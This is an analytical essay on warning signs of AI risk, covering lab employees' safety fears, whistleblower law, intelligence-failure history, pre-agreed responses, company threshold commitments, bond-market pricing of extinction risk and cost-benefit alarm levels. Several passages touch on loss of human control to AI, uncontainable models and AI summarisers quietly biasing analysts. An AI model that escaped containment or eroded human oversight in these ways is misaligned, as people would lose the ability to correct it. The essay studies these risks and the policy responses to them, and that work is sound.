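Some doubts inside AI companies are becoming public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. It reports that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

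OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may hold back even if doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Its head of alignment had already written publicly that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. Some of the people in charge say much the same as their worried staff, so this is not preference falsification on the East German scale.

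Two dozen sources can't show what share of several thousand employees agree. A regular anonymous survey could, especially if an outside body ran it and published the trend. The employees also worry mainly about models that nobody can contain. Institutions slowly ceasing to need people is a different danger, and officials, judges and nurses are better placed to notice it.

Whistleblower laws give them little help. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) protects certain employees of AI developers who report a catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. A benefits officer who realizes that nobody in the office can overrule the software doesn't work for a developer and has no such incident to report. If every step was lawful, the officer may have no violation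 to report under other laws either.

### A response agreed in advance

The most studied case of ignored warnings is Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The historian Wohlstetter found in *Pearl Harbor* that several US agencies each held part of the evidence. Some of it got lost among signs that Japan would attack elsewhere, bureaucracy delayed some, and secrecy kept some from the people who needed it. In the book's foreword, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling called the failure "a supremely ordinary blunder" by a remarkably well-informed government. He thought the greater danger was "a poverty of expectations", in which officials watch for a few familiar threats instead of the likely ones.

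The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that reorganization can't prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He was also sceptical of the usual remedies, since leaders don't have time to hear several advocates argue every question, and an official devil's advocate can create new problems. The Yugoslav estimate of 1990 supports him, since it was clear, correct and delivered in time, but leaders dismissed it.

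Agreeing on a response beforehand might avoid this problem, because nobody would have to persuade leaders during the crisis. In 2021 the United States moved troops near Afghanistan before it needed them, so reinforcements reached Kabul within 48 hours. Federal law sets a 90-day deadline for regulators to act when an American bank has nearly run out of capital. But that rule didn't help with Silicon Valley Bank, because its reported capital looked healthy. An automatic response can fail if the figure that triggers it is misleading, and people have a reason to manipulate that figure.

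The other objection is that false alarms can lead people to ignore later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. But in the late 1990s, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people in South Carolina who had been ordered to evacuate for hurricanes that then struck elsewhere, and found that the false alarms had little effect on their later decisions. False alarms may do less harm when people can see that the danger was real and narrowly missed them.

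Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already made threshold commitments. Each tests its models for dangerous abilities, requires stronger safeguards above certain levels, and promises to withhold a model if those safeguards are missing (Mengesha 2026, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*). But each company decides mainly for itself, and regulators, cloud providers and power companies don't know how the others would respond in a crisis. Anthropic also says it may lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without them.

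Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and agencies file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. Some could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. He points to experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When the players didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed. That is a bad sign for efforts to prevent gradual disempowerment, where nobody knows the threshold or whether one exists.

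The companies' thresholds are also based on what a model can do, so they could all work as intended while people lost influence to models that passed every test. A parliament could instead set a threshold for how well officials catch errors. For example, it could require an agency to give a third of its cases back to people if its officials catch fewer than 70% of planted errors two years in a row.

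### Where the analogy may fail

When a bank closes or a president flees, everyone knows whether the forecast was right. But a society that had lost its influence to AI might still hold elections, convene parliament and pay salaries on time. No institution would have collapsed by the usual definition, because people would still obey and pay, so two analysts studying the same country in 2040 could disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

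Forecasters could avoid part of this problem by predicting something narrower. "By 2032, most ministries will be unable to process half their normal cases in a week without AI" is easy to score, unlike "people will lose control of the state." But the narrow forecast could come true even if voters kept full control of policy, or prove false even if they lost it.

The forecasters may depend on AI as well. Three analysts who each miss 20% of warning signs, independently of one another, will all miss a given sign 0.8% of the time. If they rely on the same AI system to summarize the evidence and the misses come from that system, the figure rises to 20%. The system could cause these misses without deceiving anyone, for instance by treating heavy use of AI as normal. Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude already used Claude to rate them, although people checked a sample. A government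 could keep one team that works from original records without AI, as a control group.

The most damaging difference with AI is that a loss of control may become irreversible before the warning signs are clear. After a failed bank or a lost war, other institutions learn and try again. If the whole society loses the ability to change course, no one will be able to apply what the first clear case teaches. Early responses could also make the signs harder to read. Du Plessis and colleagues cite evidence that acting on a warning can change a system so much that the usual signals stop working. Partial bans on AI might do this, for example by driving its use out of official records.

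The historical record offers good reasons to measure the right things early and to decide on responses in advance. But it can't provide a probability of losing control to AI, because its base rates are for bank failures and coups, which are different events.

### Could markets price the risk?

Investors might supply the missing probability. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that the prospect of AI that transforms the economy should push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer, and no reason if they expect to be dead, so in both cases borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings.

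In the simplest version, *r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *θg*. Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *θ* is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With *ρ* = 1%, *δ* = 0 and *θ* = 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

The 30-year real interest rate was 1.6% in May 2023. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used such low rates as evidence that transformative AI was far away. By March 2026 the rate had reached 2.75%. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what investors would demand if they shared Silicon Valley's expectations for AI.

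That is right if investors are nearly certain, but the rate responds weakly to smaller chances. A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years makes *δ* about 0.35% a year, which raises the 30-year rate by only 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance raises it by 2.3 points. A chance of explosive growth early in the period has almost the same effect, because an extra dollar would be worth very little to people who had become very rich. By August 2026 the rate was around 3%, 1.4 points higher than in May 2023. If fear of extinction explained all of that increase, investors would be pricing in a chance of about 34%. If it explained a fifth, the chance would be about 8%.

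Hardly anyone thinks AI explains all of the recent rise in bond yields, and there is no agreement on its share. Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reports that heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies was a leading factor. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. This borrowing reflects how much the companies want to build, so it doesn't show what bond investors believe about the future. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth.

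Closer tests have gone against the theory. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which an online forecasting community expected general AI sooner. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) found that the long-run real rate had risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but that estimates of it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points during the three-day periods around AI news.

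Economists have several explanations for the falls:

- Investors may now expect slower growth in consumption, or think an extreme outcome less likely.
- The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save much of their income, which would increase the demand for safe bonds.
- AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields are bad news about growth.
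- AI may create much better things to buy later. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that people would then save more, not less.

With this many explanations, almost any movement in yields fits one of them. In August 2026 a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank suggested that rising yields might reflect an expected AI productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). In October, Yardeni (2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*) linked a sharp fall in yields to fears about AI and growth, although that day's high inflation figures would normally have raised yields.

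Even a perfect version of the method would miss gradual disempowerment. Chow and colleagues model two scenarios, growth above 30% a year and human extinction. A slow loss of influence may involve neither. People could lose influence while the economy grows by 5% a year and they still collect and spend the interest on their bonds. In the formula, raising growth from 2% to 5% adds three percentage points to the interest rate whether or not people's votes still matter. An investor who foresaw the loss of influence would have no obvious way to profit from it, and a prediction market would need an event that settles the bet. Markets could price narrower questions, such as whether labour's share of income will fall below 45% by 2032.

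### At what probability is acting worthwhile?

A government can act sensibly without a precise probability if it knows roughly how much harm its mistakes would do. Let *F* be the loss from acting needlessly and *M* the net loss from failing to act when action was needed. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of the danger is higher than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If *M* is 19 times *F*, that threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

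The right level depends on the response. Suppose permanently losing influence would do as much damage as losing one year's national income, and call that damage 100. The figures below are illustrative, and each response includes the cheaper ones above it.

| Response | Total cost | Chance that it prevents the loss | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the cheaper response above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
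| Run offices without AI for a week each year and publish the results | 0.01 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Also keep trained staff and working alternatives | 0.5 | 30% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Also stop automating government for five years | 10 | 50% | 20% | 47.5% |

The last column is the one to use. At a probability of 25%, stopping automation has an expected benefit of 0.25 × 50 − 10 = 2.5, so it is better than doing nothing. But keeping trained staff has an expected benefit of 0.25 × 30 − 0.5 = 7. Stopping automation adds 9.5 to the cost and only 20 percentage points to the chance of success, so it is better than keeping trained staff only when the probability is above 9.5/20, or 47.5%.

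These levels depend heavily on the assumed damage. If the damage were ten times as large, every level would fall to a tenth of its value, and stopping automation would be worthwhile above 4.75%. If it were a tenth as large, stopping automation would never be worthwhile. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might choose a low damage figure, since people could lose influence while getting richer, and someone who values self-government might choose a very high one. They could agree on every forecast and still want different alarm levels. There is less room to disagree about the damage from extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much existential risk is acceptable in return for faster growth, and concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety even under fairly conservative assumptions.

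False alarms damage credibility, which raises the alarm level, the probability of danger at which a response is worthwhile. Suppose a false alarm makes a government 10 percentage points less likely to heed a later warning, and there is a 20% chance that a later warning will be correct. Keeping trained staff prevents an expected loss of 30 when the danger is real, so the false alarm adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.2 × 30 = 0.6, which is more than the response itself costs. The alarm level for keeping trained staff, compared with doing nothing, then rises from 1.7% to about 3.6%.

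The remaining choice is whether to act now or wait for better evidence, which *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats as the central problem for an intelligence analyst. Suppose the probability of danger is 5% and two more years would show for certain whether it is real. Keeping trained staff now has an expected benefit of 0.05 × 30 − 0.5 = 1.0. If waiting did no harm, the government could save the money in the 95% of cases without danger, and the expected benefit would be 0.05 × (30 − 0.5), or about 1.5. But if the experienced staff retire in the meantime and the response then works only 10% of the time, the expected benefit of waiting falls to 0.05 × (10 − 0.5), or about 0.5.

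Waiting is the better choice only if the response would still work at least 20.5% of the time two years later, about two-thirds as often as it would now. Real evidence won't remove all doubt, so the true threshold is higher. A government could estimate how fast its options are disappearing by running the same offices without AI every year and recording how much longer the work takes.
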